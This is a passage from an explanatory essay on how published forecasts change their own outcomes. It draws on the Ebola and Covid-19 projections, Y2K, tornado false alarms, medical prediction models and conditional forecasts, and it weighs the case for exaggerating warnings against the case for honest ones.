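|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The projections in the table leave out the correction for missed cases, so they can fairly be compared with reported cases. People often compare reported cases with the projection of 1.4 million instead, which is unfair because that figure includes the correction.

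Publishing the projection did not start Liberia's recovery, because weekly cases there had peaked at about 600 in mid-September and the CDC released the projection on September 23. President Obama had already pledged $763 million and 3,000 troops by then. Officials may have seen the projection before the public did, and earlier warnings may have helped persuade them to send aid. But much of the aid arrived too late to explain the fall in cases. The New York Times reported in April 2015 that nine of the eleven treatment units built by the US military in Liberia had never treated an Ebola patient.

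There is better evidence that Liberians were already responding to the epidemic around them. In Lofa county, cases fell after health workers provided treatment beds and worked with local communities. The CDC also cited reports that more families were accepting safe burials. People who had watched relatives die after a funeral could learn from that experience that funerals were dangerous, even if they had never heard of the projection for January.

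The model was also wrong, in opposite directions in the two countries. Sierra Leone received extra help but still had more cases than the CDC had projected it would have without any, which a successful warning can't explain. For Liberia, the main weakness was the length of the projection. Meltzer and colleagues advised that it might be better to project only about three months ahead, but their January figure was 145 days beyond their last data. Over 145 days, cases multiply by about 152 if they double every 20 days, but by only about 56 if they double every 25 days. A small error in the growth rate, or a small change in behaviour, could therefore remove nearly two thirds of the projected cases.

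The published warning probably had little effect on what happened in Liberia. It may have had more effect in Sierra Leone, where weekly cases did not peak until mid-November, but there is no count of how many beds or staff it brought there.

### Covid-19 in March 2020

On March 16, 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. They projected about 510,000 deaths from the new coronavirus in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments imposed no controls and people did not change their behaviour. They called this situation unlikely, and wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour without being ordered to.

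The researchers assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at first and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They projected that 81% of the population would catch the virus if people didn't change their behaviour. If policies slowed the epidemic without stopping it, they projected about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain. Under stricter policies, triggered whenever intensive care cases passed a threshold, they projected between 5,600 and 120,000 deaths over two years, depending on the measures, the threshold and how infectious the virus was.

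The prime minister asked people to avoid non-essential contact that same day, and a week later he ordered them to stay at home. The United Kingdom had recorded more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2020 and passed 150,000 in January 2022, even though vaccines were available in the second year. Deaths stayed far below the 510,000 that the team had projected if there were no response, but exceeded even its highest projection for the stricter policies. The comparison isn't exact, because the government did not follow the model's automatic thresholds and more infectious variants appeared. Still, it doesn't support the idea that all the team's projections were too pessimistic.

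Nine days after the report, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000, a figure that proved far too low. Some commentators presented this as an admission that the earlier figure of half a million had been wrong. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, checked the news article behind one such claim and found that it linked the lower figure to continuing restrictions and extra hospital capacity. The original report had also given totals near 20,000 for strict measures. Stating the condition beside every figure would have made this misunderstanding less likely.

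The report probably affected policy. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had informed decisions in the preceding weeks, and that they had concluded only in the few days before publication that a milder policy would overwhelm hospitals. Some of this influence came before publication, since Imperial's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020) is dated March 2. But Italy had already imposed a national lockdown, and other countries were following. Britain would probably have done the same without the report, perhaps a week or two later. When infections are doubling every few days, a delay of that length can cause many deaths, so the report could have mattered even if it only brought the decision forward.

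Many people would also have stayed at home without an order. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used American mobile phone data to compare visits to shops in neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits fell by 60% overall, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall. The comparison separates the effect of government orders from that of people's own choices, but people who stayed at home voluntarily may have done so partly because of the Imperial forecast. The data don't separate the forecast's effect from that of other things that frightened people, including pictures of Italian hospitals.

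The evidence most often quoted in the model's favour is weak. In June 2020, Imperial researchers estimated that restrictions had prevented 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by May 4. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) gives the United Kingdom's share as 470,000. *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* explains that the researchers compared actual deaths with the deaths their own model predicted without interventions. If many people would have stayed at home anyway, the restrictions prevented fewer than 3.1 million deaths.

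Blood tests provide a better check. A large antibody survey of England in the summer of 2020 found that only about 6% of adults had caught the virus, so a shortage of people to infect did not end the first wave. The survey's researchers, also at Imperial, estimated that about 0.9% of infected people had died, the same share the March report had assumed. The projection of half a million deaths was therefore reasonable for a country that carried on as normal, though no country was likely to do that.

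### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, forecasters warned that this would make payrolls, power stations and telephone networks fail. In January 1999, The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported that 15% of companies in the United States and half of those in Japan were expected to suffer a business-critical failure.

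The United States spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Some estimates for the world were as high as $500 billion. When the date came, some credit card companies billed customers twice, Medicare payments were late and a spy satellite system worked less well than usual, but there was no serious disruption anywhere. Researchers could not observe Britain without restrictions in 2020, but they could compare countries after Y2K because some had prepared much less than others.

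Quiggin (2005) used the comparison in *The Y2K scare* to argue that most of the spending was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italians worked only on critical systems. Many small businesses and schools elsewhere did little or nothing, yet they and Italy had few problems, if any. Quiggin accepted that repairs had prevented some minor failures, but he thought most organisations should have waited and fixed their systems if they broke.

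The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with UN support, compared Y2K spending in 50 countries. Its spending index, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, but outcomes were roughly the same everywhere.

One reply from defenders of the spending is that poorer countries relied less on computers. This can't explain much of the variation in the index, which already adjusts for the number of automated systems, and Quiggin thought the argument absurd when applied to Italy. But it could explain some of the variation if Sweden's systems were more complicated and more closely connected.

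A better reply is that late starters could do the same work more cheaply. Repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996, but better automatic tools later cut this to a few cents. Late starters could also use lists of safe equipment that others had paid to compile. A low budget therefore didn't always mean little repair work. Quiggin answered that if waiting was so much cheaper, Australia should have waited too. But somebody had to develop the tools and test the equipment first.

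National figures also left out some of the work. Motorola's $225 million budget paid for repairs at its factories abroad and for support that kept paging and radio networks in Italy running, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. The Senate committee added that many countries did a lot of work in the last two months of 1999 and that some set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

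The warnings clearly caused much of the spending. The governments of the United States, Britain and Australia ran campaigns to alert small firms, and spending was highest where alarm was greatest. The number of failures the repairs prevented is harder to establish. In surveys taken before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, though the public had noticed almost none of them. These results show that the fault was real and widespread, but they also support Quiggin's view that companies could often fix it after it appeared.

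Organisations would have done some of the year 2000 repair work without public alarm. A bank that calculated 30-year mortgages needed programs that could handle dates after 1999 long before 2000, so it had good reason to correct them early. The US Commerce Department thought that some of the spending was on equipment that firms would otherwise have bought later.

But the most frightening predictions came from overestimating how many embedded chips would fail. These chips were a particular worry because they were built into lifts, factories and power stations and would be very hard to replace. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs cannot account for that difference. The Senate committee still judged the spending necessary, because the evidence in 1998 and early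 1999 had pointed to a serious danger.

Both sides had reputations to protect. Officials were assessing their own programme, and Quiggin had called the danger exaggerated in newspaper columns in 1999. In a separate article, *Y2K*, he recalled that everyone claimed victory on New Year's Day. Most likely, repairs prevented many errors in accounts and payrolls, and the predicted collapse of power and transport would not have happened even without them.

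### What false alarms do to trust

A preventive warning that works can look like a false alarm. People hear that 1.4 million will fall ill, see that far fewer do, and may take the next warning less seriously. Quiggin noted the opposite danger, that officials can always credit their programme when nothing happens. Tornado warnings give clearer evidence about false alarms. They cannot prevent a tornado, so if none appears, the warning was a false alarm.

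In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested whether tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004 killed or injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, which is the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. They allowed for other differences, such as the tornado's strength.

"False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties" reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, depending on how the area and period were defined. The ratio fell nationally during the study period, and the paper estimates that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

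These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe what people did when they heard a warning. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, such as weaker houses or more tornadoes at night. Their statistical controls reduce this problem but can't remove it.

In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of winter nights. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated before a freeze brought a much larger penalty. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt, and some also saw the probability of freezing. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the advice was a false alarm.

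Participants made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. An adviser can achieve a very low rate only by staying silent on some nights when the risk justifies salting. A small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference, but participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were told the probability. In earlier experiments with a similar task, Joslyn and LeClerc found that probabilities also increased trust in the forecast and made people less reluctant to act after wrong forecasts.

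Someone who hears "a 30% chance of ice" needn't conclude that the forecaster was wrong when the roads stay clear. But participants in these experiments made many decisions and saw the result each time. A government may face one pandemic in a generation, so its citizens have little chance to learn what the probabilities in its warnings mean. The experiments also didn't test warnings that prevent what they predict, because salting a road doesn't affect the temperature.

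### The argument for exaggerating

If people often ignore honest warnings, a forecaster may be tempted to exaggerate. The argument for doing so needs six premises:

1. The harm is serious, and people can reduce it.
2. They will do too little if they hear an honest forecast.
3. A more alarming forecast will make them do more of what helps.
4. The extra precautions are worth more than they cost.
5. No honest statement would work as well.
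6. Preventing the harm matters more than being truthful about it.

The argument has some merit. For the town in the first flood example, the honest forecast is the self-consistent one, 0.465. Suppose that a flood would cost $100 million and that precautions would cost $60 million multiplied by the square of the forecast, reaching the full $60 million if the forecaster announced a certain flood. Precautions cost proportionately less at lower forecasts because people take the cheapest ones first.

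| Published forecast | Actual chance of a flood | Expected flood damage | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.465 | 0.465 | $46.5m | $13.0m | $59.5m |
| 0.6 | 0.368 | $36.8m | $21.6m | $58.4m |
| 0.8 | 0.224 | $22.4m | $38.4m | $60.8m |
| 1 | 0.08 | $8.0m | $60.0m | $68.0m |

Publishing 0.6 instead of the honest forecast would save the town about $1.1 million. But publishing 0.8 would cost the town more than publishing the honest forecast, even though it more than halves the chance of a flood. The forecaster has to know how people will respond and what their precautions will cost to exaggerate by the right amount. With that knowledge, she could instead tell the town that spending another $8.6 million on precautions would reduce expected damage by $9.7 million.

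The small gain also depends on people continuing to believe her. Suppose residents discover that the honest figure was 0.465 when she published 0.6, and the following year they scale her forecast down in the same proportion. To get the same response, she must now publish 0.77. If they discover that too, she needs almost exactly 1 in the third year, and in the fourth no probability is high enough. If she instead publishes the honest 0.465 in the second year, residents will treat it as 0.36, and the chance of a flood will be 0.54, which is higher than if she had never exaggerated.

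People may take longer than this to learn, especially when the danger is rare. A forecaster who expects to issue only one warning in her career might therefore get away with it. But her colleagues will need people to believe them later, and a public that distrusts one health agency may distrust others.

The year 2000 problem is the best historical example for defenders of exaggeration. The computing magazine Communications of the ACM claimed that serious disruption could have occurred if media hype had not prompted so much work in the last six months. This may be true of some organisations, but the magazine did not compare them with organisations that had missed the hype. Quiggin's evidence suggests that many of those that missed it did well. If he is right about the waste, the hype also led people to spend billions on checking equipment that would not have failed.

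Alarm can also prompt the wrong action. Officials in 1999 feared that people would hoard medicines or empty their bank accounts. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day. The Senate committee credited Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, with preventing stockpiling by giving reassuring assessments. A more frightening forecast might have led to more repairs, but also to bank runs like the one in Merton's example.

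The fifth premise is also doubtful. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, people took more notice of the advice when they also saw honest probabilities. Meltzer and colleagues gave governments a strong reason to hurry without having to claim that 1.4 million cases were likely. They showed that each month's delay would roughly triple the peak of the epidemic.

As for the last premise, people who pay for precautions have a claim to know the real risk. Some residents of the flood town might prefer to keep their money and accept more danger, and a false forecast takes that choice away. This objection is weaker when one person's carelessness endangers others, as in an epidemic, but then a government can require precautions openly.

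Forecasters are also poorly placed to judge when the premises hold. Quiggin pointed out that anyone who advised waiting for computers to fail risked blame and lawsuits if something went wrong, and gained little if nothing did. Advocates of a full repair programme risked almost nothing, because they could attribute the lack of failures to the repairs. A forecaster in that position has reason to overestimate how much people need to be warned and underestimate what the precautions will cost, even if she doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

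## When a forecast that changes its outcome is still useful

A forecaster who refuses to exaggerate might publish the forecast she expects to be most accurate after people have reacted to it, and her employer might judge her by the same standard. Hospitals often judge prediction models this way, which can lead them to keep a harmful model or scrap a good one.

### An accurate model that harms patients

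*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to relieve the symptoms of patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the centre has stopped treating the patients it could have helped.

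Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. The centre used to treat them all, and now treats only those whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survivors when all were treated | Survivors with the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC, the most popular measure of its performance, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC measures discrimination, or how well the model separates survivors from patients who died. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises here because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the groups.

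Checking the model's calibration would have revealed a change. A model is well calibrated if its predictions match actual survival rates, so that about 40% of patients survive among those given a 40% chance. Only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive, so the model is no longer well calibrated. But researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination. And if the centre refitted the model to its new records, the model would predict 20% for these patients, the centre would go on refusing to treat them, and both calibration and discrimination would look good.

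Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that discrimination will stay the same or improve under these conditions:

- The hospital previously treated everybody or nobody.
- The model divides patients into two groups, and the hospital now treats only the group with the better predicted outcome.
- The mix of patients stays the same, and the outcome is not certain in either group.
- Treatment does not make the good outcome less likely in either group.

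The model does harm if the hospital used to treat everybody and the group that loses treatment would have benefited from it. If the hospital used to treat nobody, the same rule can improve discrimination by helping the patients with good prospects. The AUC can therefore rise by the same amount in two hospitals while patients become worse off in one and better off in the other, however well the model performed on old records.

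The proof doesn't show how many models in use are harmful, because most hospitals treat some patients and not others, and most models use more than one yes-or-no feature. In simulations, though, harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

A falling score can be equally misleading. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast models that predict death with models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can follow them up. Suppose a readmission model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of returning and another 100 a 10% chance, and follow-up visits cut returns in the first group to 15%. The visits spare fifteen people another hospital stay, but they also lower the model's AUC from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might stop using the model even though it had helped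 patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model was well calibrated on past records and stays well calibrated once doctors use it to choose treatments, then for every group of patients either the treatment didn't change or the change had no effect. The old and new survival rates must be equal because both match the same prediction. Such a model hasn't improved any treatment decision, although it may still help a family prepare or a ward plan its beds.

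Some correct forecasts are still useful. In the flood example, publishing the self-consistent forecast of 46.5% prevents many floods, even though it would have been badly calibrated on past years without a forecast, when the chance was 80%. But it doesn't tell residents everything they need to know.

### One figure for each option

A resident who reads "46.5%" may take it as the risk if the town does nothing. If she also knows that a full response would lower the risk to 8%, she will think the response reduces the risk by 38.5 percentage points, when it reduces it by 72. If $100 million of damage is at stake and a full response costs $60 million, she would wrongly conclude that the response isn't worth the money.

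A conditional forecast gives a separate figure for each of several possible responses, such as "80% if nothing is done, 8% with the full response". Publishing the forecast changes how much people do, but both figures stay true because each applies only to a stated level of response.

The forecaster can add figures for other options, such as a response at 60% of the full level, which had the lowest total cost in the earlier example. She had to exaggerate to get that response then, but now the town can choose it openly.

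*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct conditional forecast always exists if publishing it affects the outcome only through the action it names and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. In the paper's example, officials impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any single forecast is wrong, as it was for the mayor's flood barrier. But the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct and stays correct when published.

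A forecast of what will happen under each possible decision may not stay accurate if publishing it affects the outcome in some way other than through that decision. Suppose a regulator announces that a bank has a 10% chance of failing without a government guarantee and a 1% chance with one. Depositors read the first figure and withdraw their money before the government decides, which raises the chance of failure without a guarantee to 50%. The regulator's forecast took account of what the government might do but not what depositors might do. She could fix this by giving separate figures for whether depositors stay calm or panic.

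A hidden common cause of the decision and the outcome is harder to spot. Suppose a river is equally likely to be high or low in any week, and that with sandbags the chance of a flood is 40% at high water and 4% at low water. A council that puts out sandbags only at high water will see floods in 40% of the weeks when it uses them. If an alarming forecast persuades it to use them every week, it will see floods in only 22% of those weeks. The chance of a flood "with sandbags" depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects floods only through the sandbags. Forecasters can solve this problem by giving the chance of a flood for each water level separately.

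Without these conditions, there may still be a correct forecast, such as the 46.5% for the flood town, but the forecaster can't be sure there is one. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a correct forecast exists, and she still has to work out what it is.

Boeken and colleagues give climate projections as an example of conditional forecasts. A frightening report may persuade governments to cut emissions, but how much the planet warms at a given level of emissions doesn't depend on who has read the report. The projections could still go wrong if governments responded in a way the scenarios left out, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

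### What a conditional forecast needs to be useful

Even a correct conditional forecast improves a decision only if several conditions are met. Removing them one at a time shows why each matters.

**The forecast names options that the reader can choose.** If the flood forecaster says "80% unless the town acts", residents learn that they should do something but not whether to build a levee or buy sandbags. Naming options isn't enough if only somebody else can choose them. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, point out that what one organisation decides is often uncertain to another. The climate projections behind the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) follow several "shared socio-economic pathways", each with its own assumptions about things like carbon emissions. Governments negotiating a treaty can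 treat these partly as options. A coastal town planning a sea wall can't choose between them, and the projections don't include the likelihood of each one.

The same factor can also change from a decision into an uncertainty. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combined the work of several research teams, usually published projections for four scenarios at a time, pairing each of two versions of one factor with each of two versions of another. In early 2021, health agencies were still making decisions about vaccination and restrictions. By May, according to Runge and colleagues, the agencies seemed somewhat resigned to whatever the public chose to do, so these factors had become uncertainties.

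**People have the time and means to act on it.** A levee may cut the risk of flooding from 80% to 8%, but it won't help if it takes two years to build and the river will peak in ten days. The town needs figures for evacuation instead. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) found that the hub took five weeks on average to turn agreed scenarios into published projections. The Omicron variant emerged while one set of projections was being prepared, and the hub never released it. A change of variant later invalidated the assumptions behind half of the 14 sets it did release. On average, unforeseen variants arrived 22 weeks into the projections.

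The hub's projections could still arrive in time to inform decisions. In 2022 the hub compared offering updated boosters only to some age groups with offering them more widely. According to Howerton and colleagues, this comparison directly informed the decision to recommend the boosters for a wide age range from that September.

**The effects are known well enough to rank the options.** Suppose engineers think a levee would leave a 5% to 15% chance of a flood and pumps would leave 20% to 40%, at the same cost. The town should build the levee, even though it doesn't know either figure precisely. If the range for the levee were 5% to 35%, pumps might be better, and it might be worth paying for a survey before choosing. According to Runge and colleagues, the most important use of scenarios for a decision maker is to check whether the best option changes depending on how a major uncertainty turns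 out.

A model can rank options correctly even when its projections are inaccurate. Suppose it projects 1,000 hospital admissions without boosters and 700 with them, when the true figures would be 600 and 420. Both projections are far too high, yet they still correctly show fewer admissions with boosters. But the model overestimates the number of admissions prevented, predicting 300 instead of 180. If the campaign is worth its cost only when it prevents at least 200, the health agency will wrongly go ahead with it.

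Past records can also be misleading about the direction of an effect. People who take blood-pressure pills may have more heart attacks than people who don't, because doctors prescribe the pills to those at greater risk. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) tries to avoid this by modelling the effects of preventive treatments separately from a person's underlying risk. It applied its models to the records of 4 million people in the United Kingdom. The better model's predicted risks differed from observed risks by about 0.1 percentage points on average. This very close fit can't confirm the model's predictions for treatments people didn't have, because the records show only what happened under the treatment each person received.

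**Readers can see that the figure is conditional.** Newspapers reported the Ebola projection of 1.4 million cases without its condition, which made it look like a plain prediction. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* describes a group of modellers who published only short-term forecasts, partly because they found it hard to explain to policy-makers how a what-if calculation differs from a forecast. A resident who misses the condition in "80% if nothing is done" may decide that precautions are pointless because a flood is coming anyway. Printing the 8% beside the 80% makes that mistake less likely.

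**The combined response doesn't overshoot.** Suppose ten ambulance crews hear that the wait is 50 minutes at North Hospital and 20 at South, and each arriving patient adds 10 minutes to the next one's wait. If all ten go to South, the last one waits 110 minutes instead of the 50 it would have waited at North. Both figures were right for a crew acting alone. But publishing them also affected each crew's wait through the other crews' choices, which violates the condition in Boeken and colleagues' theorem. A dispatcher could give a correct figure for each way of dividing the crews, or tell each crew where to go.

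### Hospitals have to plan for what will happen

Conditional forecasts are less helpful to people who are affected by a decision but don't make it. Suppose a hospital will have 500 Covid-19 patients in January without new restrictions and 200 with them. Its manager can't impose restrictions, but she has to hire nurses now, so she needs to know what the government is likely to do.

If she thinks there is a 70% chance of restrictions, she can combine the two figures into an ordinary forecast, with a 70% chance of 200 patients and a 30% chance of 500. Like the clinic ordering vaccine, she then has to weigh how bad a surplus would be against how bad a shortage would be. It would be a mistake to hire nurses for the average of 290 patients just because it is the average, since in this example there will be either 200 or 500.

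Runge and colleagues argue that forecasters can turn scenarios into a proper forecast this way if the scenarios cover the main uncertainties and somebody estimates how likely each scenario is. The Covid-19 hub did not usually do this, because combining scenarios wasn't its main purpose. But the government may read the forecast too. If ministers hear that there will probably be only 200 patients, they may decide that restrictions are unnecessary, and then 500 will arrive. The forecaster therefore has to find a probability of restrictions that stays correct after ministers have seen it, and there may not be one.

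But the manager's forecast doesn't have to be public. Ministers can use the conditional figures to decide on restrictions, while the hospital privately combines those figures with an estimate of what ministers will decide. This works as long as the hospital's estimate doesn't leak and isn't part of the advice to ministers.

### Checking figures for actions nobody took

Suppose the flood town makes the full response and stays dry. Nobody will see what would have happened that year if it had done nothing, so the forecaster's 80% could have been far too high without anyone knowing. Observations can test whether a forecast is correct about actions that people might take after it, but not about actions that they certainly won't take, so Boeken and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of correctness.

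The problem is especially serious in medicine. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. ECMO is a form of life support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the technology improves, some patients below the cutoff might benefit, but the hospital won't find out because it never gives them ECMO.

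Even the deaths of such patients are hard to interpret, because hospital records don't show whether the patient would have lived with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates predictions that change a patient's outcome from those that change only how it comes about. A prediction that leads doctors to withdraw treatment causes the patient's death if he would otherwise have lived, but changes only the manner of death if he would have died anyway.

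Researchers have suggested partial remedies. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which outcomes doctors observe. For patients whose outcomes weren't observed, it uses specialists' guesses about what would have happened, though the guesses may be wrong and specialists disagree. The paper still suggests that testing a model only on patients with known outcomes can be misleading, because the model may predict badly for the rest. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves a model less data to learn from.

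Scenario projections have a similar problem, since most of the scenarios never happen. Howerton and colleagues therefore separated errors caused by assumptions that didn't come true from errors in the models themselves. To test the models, they discarded weeks after an unforeseen variant had taken over and, for the remaining weeks, kept the scenarios closest to what had happened. That left 31% of the material. The hub's combined projection was more reliable than any single team's, but its 95% intervals for weekly cases were still too narrow, containing the actual number only 79% of the time.

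Projections can also be right for the wrong reasons. In 18 of 42 comparisons, the projections with the most realistic assumptions were not the most accurate. A model that tends to predict too many infections might be accurate by chance if its scenario assumes too many vaccinations. Howerton and colleagues did not test how well the hub estimated the difference between acting and not acting, which a health agency needs to know when it chooses a policy.

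The evidence for a conditional forecast is therefore usually weaker than a good weather forecaster's track record. The flood forecaster can support her 80% estimate with records from years when the town did nothing, or from similar towns that still do nothing. How much to trust that estimate depends on how closely those years and towns match the town's current situation.

### Forecasting only a few weeks ahead

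Some forecasters avoid both objections by predicting only the near future. New restrictions take time to affect hospital admissions, because most people who will need a bed next week have already caught the virus. A forecast of next week's admissions can therefore be correct whatever the government announces tomorrow, and the forecaster soon finds out whether she was right.

Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected forecasts of cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead from 13 teams in autumn 2020. They concentrated on the first two weeks, when they expected unknown changes in policy to have little effect. Several models predicted deaths better than a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead, but did so for cases only over shorter periods. One likely reason is that deaths come later after infection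 than positive tests do, so a change in behaviour takes longer to affect them.

*Estimation of exogenous drivers to predict COVID-19 pandemic* describes two forecasts, from a model of the epidemic in Austria, that were accurate until the government changed its restrictions. A four-week forecast made in mid-October 2020 matched the reported cases for two weeks, but then the government imposed a light lockdown and cases fell. A later forecast held for about two and a half weeks, until the government lifted a stricter lockdown.

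Short forecasts may be the better choice for a hospital manager. Howerton and colleagues compared the hub's scenario projections with other modellers' four-week-ahead forecasts. Even in the weeks when the scenarios were realistic, the projections' error score was about 1.4 times as high as the forecasts' for hospital admissions and twice as high for deaths. The forecasts had an advantage because they could usually draw on newer data, but a manager could have used that data too.

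Four weeks is long enough to postpone operations and move staff between wards, but not to train nurses or build a new unit. Short forecasts also can't replace conditional ones for a minister, because they are reliable only over periods too short for her decision to make much difference.

How short the period has to be depends on how quickly people's reactions affect the outcome. It may be a week or two for hospital admissions and several years for global temperatures. Depositors can withdraw all of a bank's cash in a day, so even a forecast for tomorrow morning may change whether the bank opens.

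## How to test and reward forecasts that affect outcomes

A forecaster's track record is weaker evidence of her skill when her forecasts affect what happens. Kopec imagines an economist whose theories are worthless, though she doesn't know it. They imply that a sound bank will soon collapse. She publishes the prediction, depositors panic, and the bank collapses. Anyone who checks her prediction against events will count it as a success. In Buck's wheat example, the economist's theory was sound but looked wrong because growers reacted to her forecast.

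### Misleading confirmation

The likelihood ratio is one measure of how strongly an observation supports a theory. It is the probability of the observation if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. A ratio above 1 supports the theory, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. In Kopec's bank example, publication would have made the bank collapse whether or not the theory was true, so the ratio is 1 and the collapse is not evidence for or against the theory.

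Many forecasts only change how likely an outcome is, and their effect on the evidence is harder to work out. Kopec shows this with an election in which three people, A, B and C, vote for X or Y. An analyst theorizes that A will vote for X, so he predicts that X will win. If he keeps the prediction to himself, each voter decides by tossing a coin. Kopec considers three ways the voters might react if the analyst announces it over a loudspeaker.

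| | Chance X wins if A votes for X | Chance X wins if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X, while A and C still toss coins | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| B and C both vote for X if A votes for Y, and otherwise toss coins | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| B and C both vote for X if A does, and otherwise toss coins | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

All three reactions make X more likely to win, so the prediction is self-fulfilling in each case. But if only B reacts, X's victory supports the theory less than it would have without the announcement. If B and C follow A, the victory supports the theory more. If B and C make up for A's vote for Y, the victory is evidence against the theory.

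Kopec admits that these examples are highly unrealistic, but he uses them to challenge the view that such problems were minor or easy to avoid, which he says prevailed among philosophers by the 1970s. Two remedies seem obvious. A researcher can keep her prediction private until she has seen the outcome, or she can treat publication as another cause and predict what will happen given that she publishes. Kopec's table shows why the second is difficult. To correct for his announcement, the analyst has to know which voters it swayed and how their votes depended on A's, not just that it helped X.

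A forecast that accounts for the effect of its own publication also tests two judgments at once. If the wheat economist forecasts $5 after allowing for the growers' reaction, and the price turns out to be $6, she may have misjudged the market or the reaction.

### Testing a forecast's effect

The simplest way to test a theory without influencing the outcome is to seal the forecast. A researcher deposits a dated copy with somebody she trusts and opens it after the event. If her theory of bank failures does well on sealed forecasts, the reason can't be that her forecasts made depositors panic. But sealed forecasts don't show what effect publication would have had, and nobody can use them as warnings.

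To measure the effect of a forecast, researchers have to compare people who receive it with people who don't. Suppose a flood agency sends its forecasts to 50 towns and withholds them from 50 others. Ten of the towns with forecasts flood, compared with 18 of those without. If towns had to ask for the forecasts, the difference may only reflect that cautious towns were more likely to ask. If the agency chose the towns at random, the two groups should be alike on average except for the forecasts. Even then, 100 towns are too few to rule out chance. The 95% interval for the effect would run from a reduction of about 33 percentage points to an increase of about 1.

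Withholding a forecast from some people also works as a test only if the forecast doesn't affect them indirectly. If an economist sends a wheat forecast to half the growers in a country, the reaction of those growers changes the price for all growers. Researchers then have to randomly choose whole markets or schools to receive the forecast, instead of individuals, which leaves fewer cases to compare.

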